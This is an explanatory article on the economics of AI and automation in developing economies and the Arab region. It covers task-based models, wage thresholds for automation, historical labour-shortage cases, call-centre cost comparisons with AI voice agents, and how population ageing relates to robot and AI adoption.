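# Will AI and Automation Assist or Replace Workers in Developing Economies? Wages, Age Structure and the Arab Region

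## How technology replaces workers and how it assists them

Automation means that a machine or program does a task that a worker used to do. Augmentation means that a tool helps a worker do more or better work while staying in charge of the task. Every wave of technology since the power loom has brought some of each, and economists still disagree about which will dominate as artificial intelligence (AI) spreads. Most of the evidence comes from rich countries, where wages are high, populations are ageing and most workers are employees. In low- and middle-income economies, labour is cheap, the population is often young, and many people work outside the firms that buy machines. These conditions might shield workers from automation, but they might also leave the few good jobs, in offices, call centres and export factories, most at risk. The question is especially pressing for governments in the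 Arab region, where many young people leave university for a labour market with few formal jobs.

According to the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), the press release for its annual flagship report, AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, provided that governments quickly close gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions. In the report itself, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the bank's economists expect AI to disrupt only a small share of jobs in these countries for now, but warn that it could displace call-centre workers. We can see how both statements can be true by looking at tasks rather than whole jobs.

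### Jobs as bundles of tasks

A clerk in an insurance office opens claims, looks up policies, checks documents, drafts letters and talks to angry customers. A program may do one of these tasks well and the others badly.

For a long time economists had no good way to represent how technology replaces workers and assists them. They studied technology through a single formula for the whole economy, classically Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α). Here Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, A is the state of technology and α is a fixed number. Better technology raises A, which raises output and wages. Workers always receive the share 1 − α of income, however good the machines become. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI and jobs*, a review of theory and evidence, that this fixed share made the formula a poor guide once labour's share of income began to fall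 across advanced economies in the 1980s. More flexible versions vary how easily capital can replace labour, but those that treat all labour alike cannot explain why the number of typists fell after 1980 while other clerical jobs grew.

The task model, which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo did much to develop, treats production as a list of tasks that must all be done. One task can't substitute for another: on an assembly line, welding the chassis doesn't remove the need to install the brakes. Within a single task, however, a machine can substitute for a worker. The firm chooses whichever costs less per unit, so the outcome depends heavily on wages. When machines improve or become cheaper, they take over some tasks, and the remaining workers do a different mix of tasks than before. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues give the example of bank tellers, who moved from handling cash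 to serving customers.

The effect on workers as a group is easiest to follow with the identity W = s × Y, where W is an industry's total wage bill, Y is the value the industry adds, and s is the share of that value that goes to workers.

The displacement effect is the fall in demand for labour when machines take over tasks, and it lowers labour's share of value added, s. The productivity effect raises value added, Y, because lower costs increase sales and output, which also expands the tasks that people still do. The reinstatement effect is the rise in demand for labour when new tasks for people appear, and it raises s. In a hypothetical case where automation cuts labour's share from 60 to 54 per cent, value added must grow by about 11 per cent to restore the wage bill. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that automation always reduces labour's share and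 may reduce the demand for labour even while it raises productivity, whereas new tasks always raise both labour's share and the demand for labour.

They also applied the model to industry data for the United States, where employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades. They attributed the slowdown to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, and to weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. However, they inferred the movement of tasks from industry totals and did not observe firms reassigning work, so other factors that reduce labour's share, such as weaker bargaining power, could be mistaken for displacement.

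The American balance of effects may also not hold in poorer countries, because new tasks do not necessarily appear where old ones disappear. In the first half of 2025, the share of online vacancies that listed AI skills was more than five times higher in high-income than in middle-income countries, according to the World Bank.

Productivity gains can also be too small to help anyone much. Acemoglu and his co-authors use the term "so-so automation" for machines that are barely better than the people they replace. If a system handles half of an office's cases at 98 per cent of what clerks cost, half the clerks lose their work, but the total cost of handling cases falls by only 1 per cent and customers hardly notice. A large saving, by contrast, may create jobs in another sector and another town, because households that grow richer tend to buy more health care but not necessarily more fridges.

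In its basic form, the model compares the economy before and after the change and assumes that displaced workers find other work immediately, perhaps at lower pay. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues object that real workers go through unemployment, lack the skills that growing sectors need, and may take a long time to move.

### A hundred clerks

Suppose an office employs 100 clerks who each settle 10 cases a day, for a total of 1,000. The office then buys a tool that halves the time per case, so each clerk can settle 20 a day. It now needs one clerk for every 20 cases a day.

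| Demand for cases | Cases a day | Clerks needed | Price elasticity behind this demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1,000 | 50 | 0 |
| Up by half | 1,500 | 75 | about 0.6 |
| Tripled | 3,000 | 150 | about 1.6 |

The tool is the same in every row, and only the customers' response differs. The last column shows that response as a price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales react to price. The calculation assumes that the price of a case halves along with the working time. Employment stays at 100 if demand doubles, which requires an elasticity of exactly one.

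That assumption overstates how far the tool would lower the price, because the cost of a case includes rent, managers and the tool's supplier as well as clerks' wages. If wages made up half the price and the tool were free, halving the clerks' time would cut the price by a quarter, and demand would double only if its price elasticity were about 2.4. Demand for few services is that responsive, though it might be for a service that people could not afford before. New tasks can offset some of the job losses. If demand stayed the same but the office assigned 15 people to handle appeals and check the tool's mistakes, it would end with 65 clerks instead of 50.

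In the same office, a clerk who kept her job handles twice as many cases and still decides each one. A researcher who timed her would record a large gain from augmentation, while the 50 clerks who left would say the tool replaced them. Both accounts are accurate, because augmentation describes what happens to a worker at her task and replacement describes what happens to the number of workers. A trial that measures output per clerk therefore cannot, on its own, show how many clerks an employer will want in a few years. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues argue more generally that the same technology may replace workers in one setting and complement them in another, depending on how firms organise the work.

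Pay depends on which of the clerk's tasks the tool does. In a model by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, a tool that takes over the expert part of a job, such as judging whether a claim is valid, lets more people qualify for the job. Employment may rise, but the pay premium shrinks. A tool that takes over the simple part, such as typing the letter, leaves a harder job that fewer people can do and that pays better. For countries short of specialists, the main attraction can be that more people are able to do the work. The World Bank gives the example of medical images, where AI can shift screening from specialists to health workers with less training.

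### Robots, process software and generative AI

"Technology" in the clerks example could mean several kinds of technology, which differ in who pays for what and when. Three kinds matter most for jobs in developing economies.

Most of the cost of an industrial robot comes before it produces anything. The factory buys the arm and the equipment around it, pays engineers to build it into the production line, and later pays for maintenance. The investment makes sense when the line runs for long hours and the product seldom changes. Robots can do repetitive physical tasks in controlled surroundings, such as welding, painting and moving parts, but smallholder farms and street stalls do not provide these conditions.

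Process software covers payroll systems, accounting packages and programs that move data from one form to another. A firm pays for a licence and for organising its records and procedures, and each additional transaction then costs almost nothing. The software carries out what economists call routine tasks, which a programmer can write down as explicit rules. It has long threatened bookkeeping and data entry jobs, but it is of little use to a business that keeps no digital records.

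Generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or computer code, reverses this cost structure. The developer spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a leading model, while the user pays a subscription, a small fee per use, or nothing. The World Bank reports that the price of output at the level of the first ChatGPT fell from about $20 to a few cents between 2022 and 2024. Because these models learn patterns from examples and do not need explicit rules, they can do cognitive work that earlier software could not, such as drafting, translating, summarising, coding and answering customers. Almost any business with a phone can try one. Among Nigerian firms that keep their books mainly by hand, 21 per cent use AI in some form, mostly chatbots on a mobile phone.

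Whether generative AI replaces clerks or assists them depends partly on the form in which a firm uses it. A chatbot answers a person's questions and leaves that person to judge the answers. An AI agent carries out a series of steps by itself, so a firm that builds agents into its workflow is closer to handing over the task. In World Bank surveys of India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, about 20 per cent of firms on average had recently used a chatbot, compared with 34 per cent in the United States. For agents or automated workflows, the figures were 10 and 24 per cent. The surveys count agents and process automation together, which suggests that the two have become hard to tell apart in offices. The same may happen with robots, since AI is beginning to control them too. If AI spreads to routine manual work, it will reach the tasks that most people in poorer countries do.

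### Which countries are meant

The World Bank sorts economies into four groups by national income per person: low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high. "Middle-income" covers both middle groups, from Kenya and Nigeria to Mexico and Brazil. "Developing" usually means low- and middle-income countries.

The Arab region usually means the 22 members of the League of Arab States, from Mauritania in the west to Oman in the east. Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Tunisia are middle-income countries with large groups of educated young people. The Gulf states (Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates) are high-income and depend on migrant labour. Sudan and Yemen are among the world's poorest countries.

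Statistical agencies define the region differently. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, publishes figures for "Arab States", a group of 12 countries made up of Iraq, Yemen and the Gulf and Levant states. It leaves out Egypt, the most populous Arab country, and the rest of North Africa. The World Bank groups the Middle East and North Africa with Afghanistan and Pakistan. A regional average from either body therefore describes any one Arab country only loosely.

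### Work in poorer economies

An office with 100 clerks is unusual in much of the world. In low- and lower-middle-income countries, nearly 90 per cent of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people and more than half work for themselves, according to World Bank figures based on ILO data. Most of these businesses are in farming, retail and hospitality, and most of the work is manual.

Self-employment changes how the three effects operate. A shopkeeper who uses a chatbot to plan her stock keeps whatever time it saves, to sell more or to rest, so within her shop the technology can only augment her work. A larger competitor that uses the same tools better can still displace her by drawing away her customers, but this is slower and harder to see than a round of layoffs. Firm surveys also miss much of it. The World Bank's AI surveys, for example, cover formal firms with five or more employees,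 which leaves out the self-employed majority.

Workers in poorer economies do fewer non-routine analytical tasks than people in the same occupation elsewhere, according to a joint ILO and World Bank paper summarised in Digital Watch's *ILO and World Bank paper says GenAI may deepen labour-market divides*. They also rely less on computers and do more routine or manual work. A secretary who mostly files paper and receives visitors has less to gain from a text generator than one who writes reports, and perhaps less to lose. Estimates of exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or help with, can therefore be wrong if they use task lists from rich countries.

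Few jobs resemble those of the hundred clerks, but they matter out of proportion to their number. Digital Watch's summary describes clerical and administrative posts in developing economies as relatively good jobs that have often given women and young workers a way into decent employment. The World Bank calculates that information technology, finance and professional services accounted for only 2 per cent of Kenya's jobs but 19 per cent of its growth between 2006 and 2019.

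## Low wages and the decision to automate

Employers who pay low wages have less to gain from buying machines, so economists have long expected automation to spread more slowly in poor countries. The task model expresses this as a threshold rule. *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) uses the version below to explain why ageing countries install more robots.

### The wage threshold

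Suppose that either a worker or a machine can do a task equally well. The worker earns a wage of W a year. The machine costs P_M a year to rent, or the equivalent in interest and wear if the firm buys it. A is the worker's productivity relative to the machine: if A is 1, they do the same amount of work in a year, and if A is 0.5, it takes two workers to match one machine. The work that a machine does in a year therefore costs W/A with labour and P_M with the machine. The firm automates the task when

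W/A > P_M

and keeps the worker otherwise.

The size of the saving also depends on how the task fits with the firm's other tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo write it as

π = (1/(1−ζ)) · [1 − (A·P_M/W)^(1−ζ)]

The fraction A·P_M/W is the machine's cost divided by the worker's cost for the same work. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, ζ (zeta), measures how far the firm shifts towards a task that becomes relatively cheaper. If ζ is zero, the firm needs its tasks in fixed proportions, like four wheels for every car, and the formula becomes 1 − A·P_M/W, the ordinary percentage saving. If ζ is larger, the firm gains a little more because it can use more of the cheaper task.

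The formula comes from the cost of making a product that requires many tasks. If machines do a share θ of the tasks and workers do the rest, the unit cost C satisfies C^(1−ζ) = θ·P_M^(1−ζ) + (1−θ)·(W/A)^(1−ζ). With no machines, C is W/A. If the firm then moves a small share of its tasks to machines, C falls by about π times that share.

The table works this out for a machine that costs $10,000 a year, with ζ at 0.5.

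| Wage W | Relative productivity A | Labour cost W/A | Saving π | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 1 | $20,000 | 0.59 | Automate |
| $10,000 | 1 | $10,000 | 0 | Keep the worker |
| $5,000 | 1 | $5,000 | −0.83 | Keep the worker |
| $5,000 | 0.25 | $20,000 | 0.59 | Automate |

At a wage of $20,000 the machine costs half as much as the worker. The square root of 0.5 is about 0.71, so π is 2 × (1 − 0.71), or about 0.59. A firm that moved a tenth of its tasks to machines would cut its production costs by just under 6 per cent. At a wage of $5,000 the machine costs twice as much as the worker, and the same move would raise costs by more than 8 per cent.

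The last row has the same low wage as the row above it, but the worker produces a quarter as much as the machine, so labour costs as much per unit of output as in the first row. Low wages protect workers from automation only where productivity is not proportionately low.

### Credit, power, taxes and scale

P_M varies a great deal between countries. A machine that sells for $50,000 and loses a tenth of its value each year costs $10,000 a year if the firm borrows at 10 per cent, and $15,000 if it borrows at 20 per cent. If power cuts or waits for spare parts stop the machine for a quarter of its working time, each useful hour costs a third more, which raises the effective annual cost from $15,000 to $20,000. Workers who can carry on by hand during a power cut are then competing with a machine that costs twice as much to use as it would in a richer country.

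Government policy can encourage firms to automate even where wages are low. A firm that pays a worker $9,000 would not buy a $10,000 machine, but a 25 per cent payroll tax raises the worker's cost to $11,250 and makes the purchase worthwhile. A subsidy that cuts the machine's cost by a fifth, to $8,000, has the same result. Levies on foreign workers act like a payroll tax.

The formula also assumes that a firm can buy machinery in any quantity, but a firm cannot buy part of a robot. Freeman (2020) estimates that each robot replaced about 15 workers on average in Chinese firms that imported robots between 2001 and 2012. A workshop with four people doing the job cannot use a robot fully, however high their wages.

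### What firms do when labour becomes scarce

High wages and machines often go together, but that does not prove that one causes the other, because productive firms can afford both. To test whether high wages lead firms to automate, researchers look for events that made labour scarcer or more expensive for reasons unrelated to firms' interest in machines. Two good cases come from the history of American farming.

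From 1942 to 1964, the bracero agreements let Mexican workers take seasonal jobs in the United States, and at its height the programme supplied almost half a million farm workers a year. The US government ended it on 31 December 1964, hoping to raise the pay of domestic farm workers. *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2017) compares six states where braceros had made up more than a fifth of hired seasonal farm labour, including California and Texas, with states that had employed few or none. Standard estimates imply that farm wages would have risen by about 12 per cent in a typical state that relied on braceros if farmers had kept the same methods and machinery. In fact, neither farm wages nor the employment of domestic workers rose faster there than elsewhere.

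Evidence from tomato growing suggests why. Harvesting machines that roughly doubled output per worker had been available since the late 1950s, but few Californian tomato growers used them until the braceros left. They then adopted the machines rapidly, unlike growers in Ohio, which the change did not affect. Growers of asparagus, lettuce, strawberries and several other crops had no comparable machine, and most of them cut production instead. Under the rule, tomato growers were already close to the threshold, so any rise in wages would have made the machine the cheaper choice, which limited how far pay could rise. The evidence on machines comes from only a few crops, so it is weaker than the evidence on wages, and Clemens and colleagues call it suggestive.

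The Great Mississippi Flood of 1927 removed farm workers more abruptly. White landowners in the region depended on low-paid Black labourers and sharecroppers, and used the law and the threat of violence to keep them. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Hornbeck and Naidu (2013) studied 163 counties in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee. By 1930, the Black share of the population had fallen by 14 per cent in flooded counties relative to unflooded ones, and it did not recover. The value of farm machinery was not clearly different in 1930, but by 1940 it had risen by 46 to 81 per cent in flooded counties relative to unflooded ones, depending on which other differences between counties the economists controlled for.

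Repairs after the flood could explain an early burst of spending, but not a gap that widened for decades. Counties near other large Southern rivers, which the flood did not reach, showed no similar change. Cheap labour had suited landowners and delayed their adoption of machines that farmers elsewhere already used. They tried hard to stop workers from leaving, and the value of their land did not jump when the workers left, so they had not simply overlooked a profitable investment.

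Both cases come from a rich country, where farmers could find machinery dealers and credit. For middle-income countries, the best evidence comes from minimum wage increases.

Fan, Hu and Tang (2021), in *Labor Costs and the Adoption of Robots in China*, compared neighbouring cities on opposite sides of provincial borders and used customs records to identify firms that imported robots. Between 2004 and 2007, a higher minimum wage had almost no effect on adoption. Between 2008 and 2012, a 10 per cent increase raised the probability that a firm adopted robots by 0.11 percentage points. This was more than half the average probability of 0.19 per cent, but amounted to only one additional firm in about 900. The timing is consistent with wages affecting automation only once labour is no longer far cheaper than robots, but a fall in robot prices could have produced the same pattern. Freeman also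 finds that minimum wages increased robot adoption in China, especially in large firms and in industries with many routine tasks.

*Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper on American manufacturing, also compares firms on either side of state borders. It finds that a 10 per cent increase in the minimum wage raises robot adoption by about 8 per cent relative to the average.

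In Turkey, the effect of a higher minimum wage on robot imports depended on firm size. The government raised the minimum wage by 33.5 per cent in 2016, and Akgunduz, Aytun and Cilasun (2024), in *The Impact of Minimum Wage Shock on Robot Adaption in Turkey*, compared firms that had many minimum-wage workers in 2015 with firms that had few. Across all manufacturers, the increase had no significant effect on robot imports. But for each additional percentage point of staff on the minimum wage, the probability of importing robots rose by 0.4 per cent in medium-sized firms and by at least 2 per cent in large ones. The response was stronger in firms whose minimum-wage staff did mostly routine work, provided that the firms were large enough.

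Only 716 of Turkey's 465,587 manufacturers had ever imported a robot, but 258 of the 2,006 with at least 250 employees had. Fewer than 5 per cent of workers in robot-importing firms earn the minimum wage, compared with more than 40 per cent of all employees. The minimum wage therefore raises costs most in firms that are too small to automate. Some of those firms may respond by cutting jobs, raising prices or paying workers informally, none of which appears in data on robot imports.

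### Expensive machines in low-wage factories

Diao, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Africa's Manufacturing Puzzle*, found that large factories in Ethiopia and Tanzania use a great deal of capital. This is unexpected if firms adopt machines because labour is expensive, since both countries are very poor. The study followed manufacturers with at least ten employees, from 1996 to 2017 in Ethiopia and from 2008 to 2016 in Tanzania, and compared their capital per worker with that of the Czech Republic, a successful exporter about twenty times richer. Capital per worker is only about 4 to 11 per cent of the Czech level across the two economies as a whole, but it is much closer to that level in manufacturing.

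| Capital per worker (Czech manufacturing = 100) | Ethiopia | Tanzania |
|---|---|---|
| All manufacturers in the data | 20 | 43 |
| Large firms (50 or more workers) | 22 | 45 |
| Large firms that appeared in 2010 or later | 24 | 59 |
| Exporters | 21 | 44 |
| The most capital-intensive tenth of large firms | 81 | 242 |

Exporters use about as much capital per worker as other manufacturers, although they might be expected to specialise in goods that need many low-paid workers. The most capital-intensive tenth of large firms produce around a quarter of manufacturing output but employ less than a tenth of manufacturing workers. The Ethiopian figures include only permanent staff, so they may overstate capital per worker in factories that also use casual labour. In Tanzania, where the figures include everyone on a contract longer than a month, capital per worker is even higher.

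These firms did not buy machines because their wage costs were high. Payroll is only 11 to 13 per cent of manufacturing value added in the two countries, compared with almost 40 per cent in the Czech Republic. A factory in either of the two countries that dismissed a third of its staff would save about 4 per cent of its value added.

Diao and colleagues explain the puzzle through world prices. Suppose a length of cloth sells for $10 on the world market, and an African mill can make it for $9 with simple equipment and many workers, or for $9.50 with modern looms. The mill chooses the simple equipment, as the wage rule predicts. Then engineers in rich countries improve the looms, and competition lowers the world price to $7. The mill can now make the cloth for $6.90 with the new looms, but the old method still costs $9. Any mill that exports or competes with imports has to buy the looms or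 close, even though local wages have not changed.

The rule still holds in this example, because the effective price of the machine has fallen below the cost of even very cheap labour. But the equipment was designed for countries where workers are expensive and where credit, electricity and technicians are plentiful. The African mill saves cheap labour but needs more credit, electricity and technicians, which are scarce there. Its costs climb steeply as it grows, so it produces less than before, and it employs fewer people for each length of cloth. Firms may also adopt such equipment for quality, since customers in rich countries will pay more for goods that only better equipment can produce.

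The growth figures fit this account. In Tanzania, output per worker in large firms grew by about 8 per cent a year, while firms with fewer than 50 employees provided most of the new jobs and showed no clear gain in productivity. Small workshops that sell to local customers can keep using old methods and taking on workers. Diao and colleagues inferred the role of imported technology from a model rather than by observing managers choose equipment. They also checked several other explanations, but high labour costs do not fit the low payroll shares, and a poor business climate does not fit the rapid entry of new firms.

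Some industries can still use more cheap labour than others. Vietnam has moved many more of its workers into sewing clothes, which needs far less capital than making cloth, while Ethiopia and Tanzania have more of theirs in textile mills. But even in Vietnam, large foreign clothing firms that arrived after 2014 use four to five times as much capital per worker as earlier arrivals.

### Software at a world price

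Expensive credit, power cuts and a shortage of repair skills slow the spread of machines in poor countries. Most of these obstacles are smaller when the machine is a program running in a distant data centre. The firm has little to finance and can buy as much or as little use as it needs, while the supplier does the repairs and pays for most of the electricity. The price, P_M, hardly differs between countries, although the wage W and the worker's productivity A still do.

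Local firms also face other barriers to using AI. According to the World Bank, businesses that do not use it mainly cite a lack of information, a lack of finance and high costs, and access to electricity and the internet varies widely between countries. These barriers do little to protect workers who serve foreign customers. An American retailer choosing between a call centre in Manila and an AI agent is limited by its own internet access and skills, not those of Philippine firms.

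Costs are easiest to compare in telephone support, because clients often buy it by the hour or minute. Most published figures come from companies that sell AI agents and benefit from making human labour look expensive. Retell AI's *Call Center Outsourcing Costs in 2026* (2026) puts the price of a human agent at $28 to $42 an hour in the United States and $5 to $16 in India and the Philippines. The Open University's *Cost Comparison of AI Receptionist vs. Human Receptionists and BPO Services* gives a similar offshore range of $5 to $15.

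Clients pay these prices, and the workers receive much less. *The Economics of Replacing Call Center Workers With AIs*, an online forum post, lists hourly wages for 2026 of $2.43 in India, $2.20 in the Philippines and $1.44 in Egypt. Fortune (2026) reports that call-centre workers earn about $243 to $1,948 a month in the Philippines, against an average of $2,866 in the United States. The rest of what clients pay covers supervisors, offices, recruitment and the outsourcing company's profit.

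Agents also spend much less than the full hour serving customers for each hour they are paid. OriginX, an AI vendor, estimates that an American agent works 150 to 200 productive minutes in an eight-hour day, or about 19 to 25 minutes per paid hour, and spends the rest on breaks, meetings, paperwork and waiting. In the wage rule, A is the number of productive minutes per paid hour and P_M is the price of a minute of AI. The table uses the same value of A for every country.

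| Who answers the call | Cost per productive minute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Agent in the United States | $0.93–2.38 | All costs, OriginX |
| Offshore agent | $0.35–0.80 | All costs, OriginX |
| Offshore agent | $0.20–0.85 | Calculated from Retell AI's $5–16 an hour |
| Agent in India | $0.10–0.13 | Wage only |
| Agent in the Philippines | $0.09–0.12 | Wage only |
| Agent in Egypt | $0.06–0.08 | Wage only |
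| AI voice agent | $0.07–0.31 | Platform prices, OriginX |

Simba Voice's *The Economics of AI Voice Agents at Scale* gives a narrower range for AI of $0.10 to $0.25 a minute, including the time the customer spends running the system. At that price, an AI agent costs the same as a worker who costs the employer about $2 to $6 an hour in total. The low-wage advantage for simple calls ends at roughly this level in 2026. Most offshore call centres charge their clients more than that, although the wages they pay are near or below the bottom of the range. An outsourcing company can therefore compete for a while by cutting overheads and profit, but it cannot cut its price far below the wage.

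The result is sensitive to the number of productive minutes. A call centre that keeps its agents busy for five hours a day would cut its cost per minute by a third to a half. The forum post puts the crossover later, projecting that AI voice agents will match the world's cheapest workers on cost around 2030 if the cost of running AI falls by 30 per cent a year. Productive time may account for much of the difference. At $0.15 a minute, an hour of AI speech costs $9, about four times the Philippine hourly wage, and a 30 per cent annual fall would take about four years to close that gap. But if a paid hour contains only 20 minutes of work, an hour of AI speech corresponds to three paid hours, and the gap is already small.

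AI agents also fail to resolve some calls, and a person then has to take over. Suppose the AI costs $0.15 a minute and handles every call first, and a human agent starts again when it fails. The AI saves money compared with an American agent at $1.50 a minute if it resolves more than 10 per cent of calls. It must resolve more than 30 per cent to save money compared with an offshore agent who costs the client $0.50 a minute. It cannot save money compared with a worker whom a local firm employs directly for $0.12 a minute, even if it resolves every call. This calculation leaves out the annoyance of customers who have to explain themselves twice.

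Open.cx's *Cost Analysis*, from another vendor, puts an outsourced human call at $3 to $8 and says that AI is 5 to 15 times cheaper for routine calls. It also says that people still handle emotional, complex and high-stakes calls better, and recommends using both. It estimates that handing most calls to AI usually becomes worthwhile at 200 to 400 incoming calls a day, because connecting the system to a firm's records is a fixed cost. Software therefore needs some scale to be worthwhile, though much less than robots do.

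Written work should be cheaper to automate than calls, because answering an email or filling in a form needs no phone line or speech recognition. AI should therefore become cheaper than workers at a lower wage in written work.

The threshold is different for a receptionist at a small clinic in Cairo who earns $1.44 an hour. Software that answered the clinic's phone would have to cost less than about 6 to 8 cents a minute to be cheaper than she is, and it would need to understand Egyptian Arabic over a poor phone line. The clinic would still have to pay most of her wage, because between calls she greets patients, finds their files and takes their payments.

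## Young and ageing populations

Wages depend partly on a country's age structure, which varies widely among middle-income countries. China's median age is 40.6, according to *Median Age by Country, 2026*. Our World in Data's *The median age in China has rapidly caught up* shows that it was 18 or 19 in the mid-1960s, and Yemen's is about the same today. United Nations estimates put the median age at about 21 in Iraq, between 24 and 25 in Egypt, and about 33 in Tunisia. Tunisia had 42 elderly people for every 100 children in 2025, about five times the median for African countries, according to Intelpoint's *Nearly half of the global population*.

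If firms buy machines because workers are scarce, China and Tunisia should automate sooner than Egypt, Iraq or Yemen. The main evidence linking age to automation comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Demographics and Automation*, which is also the source of the wage rule in the previous section.

### From scarce workers to robots

In the model, every industry needs production work, such as welding and assembly, and support work, such as clerical tasks. Production work takes strength and dexterity, so the model assigns it to "middle-aged" workers (a group that includes younger workers) and support work to older workers.

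When the population ages, production workers become scarcer and their wage rises, while the wage for support work falls. The higher production wage makes machines cheaper than the workers they would replace in more industries, so firms in those industries automate. It also makes new machines more profitable to invent, because each one saves its buyer more money. Both the adoption and the invention of machines should respond most in industries that employ many middle-aged workers and whose tasks suit robots.

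American data support this division of labour by age. The ratio of blue-collar workers to office and service workers starts to fall sharply at around age 50 to 55. In areas whose industries were more exposed to robots between 1990 and 2007, people aged 35 to 54 suffered most of the losses in jobs and pay, and those over 65 were not affected.

### The test across 60 countries

Acemoglu and Restrepo measured ageing as the change in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to people aged 21 to 55. A country that goes from 20 older people per 100 in the younger group to 30 has aged by 10 points. They used the change from 1990 to 2025, which was partly a forecast when they wrote. A robot lasts about 12 years, so a firm deciding whether to buy one has to consider which workers it could hire later.

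They compared this measure with the growth in industrial robots per thousand industrial workers between 1993 and 2014 in 60 countries. Their main estimates control for each country's region, income, population, schooling and initial age structure. A 10-point rise in the ratio was associated with 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, while the average country added about 3. Ageing alone explains about 35 per cent of the variation in robot adoption between countries, and about half of Germany's lead over the United States in robot adoption.

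Such a correlation could also arise because robots cause ageing. If robots destroy factory jobs, young people may emigrate and leave an older population behind. To address this, Acemoglu and Restrepo used birth rates from 1950 to 1984 to predict how much each country would age. Robots installed decades later could not have affected those birth rates, so any link between predicted ageing and robots is unlikely to come from migration. The resulting estimates were slightly larger than the original ones.

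Other checks support this finding. Ageing before 1990 does not predict robot adoption after 1993, which is consistent with firms responding to their present and future workforce. Within the United States, a 10-point rise in the ratio raised the probability that an area had a company specialising in robot installation by about 6 percentage points, compared with an average probability of 20 per cent.

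Ageing countries also import more of the other machines that replace production workers, including numerically controlled machine tools, automatic welders and weaving machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no such effect for manual machine tools, other non-automatic machines or computers. If the cause were simply more money to invest or a greater liking for technology, ageing countries would probably have imported more of these too.

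Economists have disagreed about which feature of a population matters for automation. Abeliansky and Prettner linked automation to slower population growth. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no robust relationship between automation and population size or growth after controlling for age structure. On their evidence, Egypt's age structure should matter more for robot adoption than its population growth rate.

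### Do young countries automate less?

Few countries in the sample could provide direct evidence on this question. Of the 60 countries, 31 belong to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich economies. The sample includes Egypt and Pakistan but excludes Iran, Kuwait, Oman, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates because they have few robots and migration heavily influences their age structure.

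A second test, on robot imports, covers 129 countries but gives more weight to those with larger manufacturing sectors, so small young economies have little effect on the result. In the slower-ageing half of these countries, robot imports between 1996 and 2015 averaged $19,000 per thousand industrial workers, less than the price of one robot.

The data also contain little information about countries that became much younger. Even in the slower-ageing half of the world's countries, the ratio of older to middle-aged people was projected to rise by 3 points on average between 1990 and 2025. The estimates therefore mostly compare countries that aged quickly with countries that aged slowly. Applying them to a country with a surge of young job seekers assumes that abundant labour discourages automation as much as scarce labour encourages it.

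Some evidence supports that assumption. When Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the effects of the two age groups separately, growth in the middle-aged population reduced robot adoption by about as much as growth in the older population increased it. They also cite Lewis, who found that American metal and equipment plants in the 1980s adopted more automation in cities that received fewer low-skilled immigrants, which implies that a larger supply of workers slowed adoption.

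Automation can be rapid even in countries that are ageing more slowly. In the slower-ageing half of the 60 countries, the number of robots per thousand workers rose from 0.4 to 1.9, almost a fivefold increase, while in the faster-ageing half it rose from 0.9 to 5.1. Young populations will also grow older. Inter Press Service reports that the median age should rise in virtually all countries, and that China's should reach 50 or more by 2050. Since firms buy robots with their future workforce in mind, automation may speed up in a young country before its workers become scarce.

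### Machines from ageing countries

A young country can use machines invented elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that a country that ages by 20 points more than another exports about twice as many robots relative to its other exports of equipment and materials. The share of robot patents among its American patents is also about 24 per cent higher. Firms installed an estimated 381,000 robots worldwide in 2017, and more than 80 per cent of them came from Germany and Japan. By then, 33 countries had more than one robot per thousand industrial workers.

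Once engineers in an ageing country have developed a machine, a factory in a young country can buy it. This weakens the protection a young population provides against automation, as the capital-intensive factories of Ethiopia and Tanzania suggest.

The effect of automation on workers depends on whether a labour shortage came first. In an ageing country, a shortage raises production workers' wages, and in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, the automation that the country develops in response reverses only part of that increase. A young country that imports the same machines has had no shortage to raise wages beforehand, and they conclude that automation there can reduce both wages and employment.

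The danger is greatest with so-so automation, where the machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker. A low-wage country that has just reached the threshold for automation is in this position.

German firms used robots more to fill gaps in the workforce, while robots in the United States displaced workers from a slightly younger workforce. In MIT News' *Study*, Acemoglu suggests that this difference may explain why workers in Germany, Japan and South Korea have fared better than American workers. The comparison is only suggestive, because these countries also differ in their labour laws and training systems.

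### Age and the adoption of AI

*Aging Economies and AI Adoption* (Nguyen, 2026), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, extends the question to 144 countries, many with young populations. It uses World Bank surveys of 89,380 formal firms from 2022 to 2025. Firms that had introduced a new process described it in their own words, and Nguyen used a language model to pick out descriptions of AI, robots or automated equipment. By this measure, 1,656 firms, or 1.9 per cent, were adopters. This share is far below the rates of chatbot use in other surveys, largely because it counts only changes that a manager described as a new way of producing something.

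| Region | People aged 65 and over per 100 aged 15–64 | Firms adopting AI or automation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 5.9 | 0.92 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 7.6 | 0.67 |
| South Asia | 10.2 | 0.16 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 13.3 | 2.49 |
| East Asia and the Pacific | 15.4 | 2.20 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 28.3 | 3.29 |
| Other high-income OECD countries | 28.4 | 1.83 |

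Adoption is generally higher in older regions, but age is not the only influence. Sub-Saharan Africa is the youngest region, yet its firms report adoption almost six times as often as South Asian firms. China, at 7.9 per cent, has one of the highest rates of any country.

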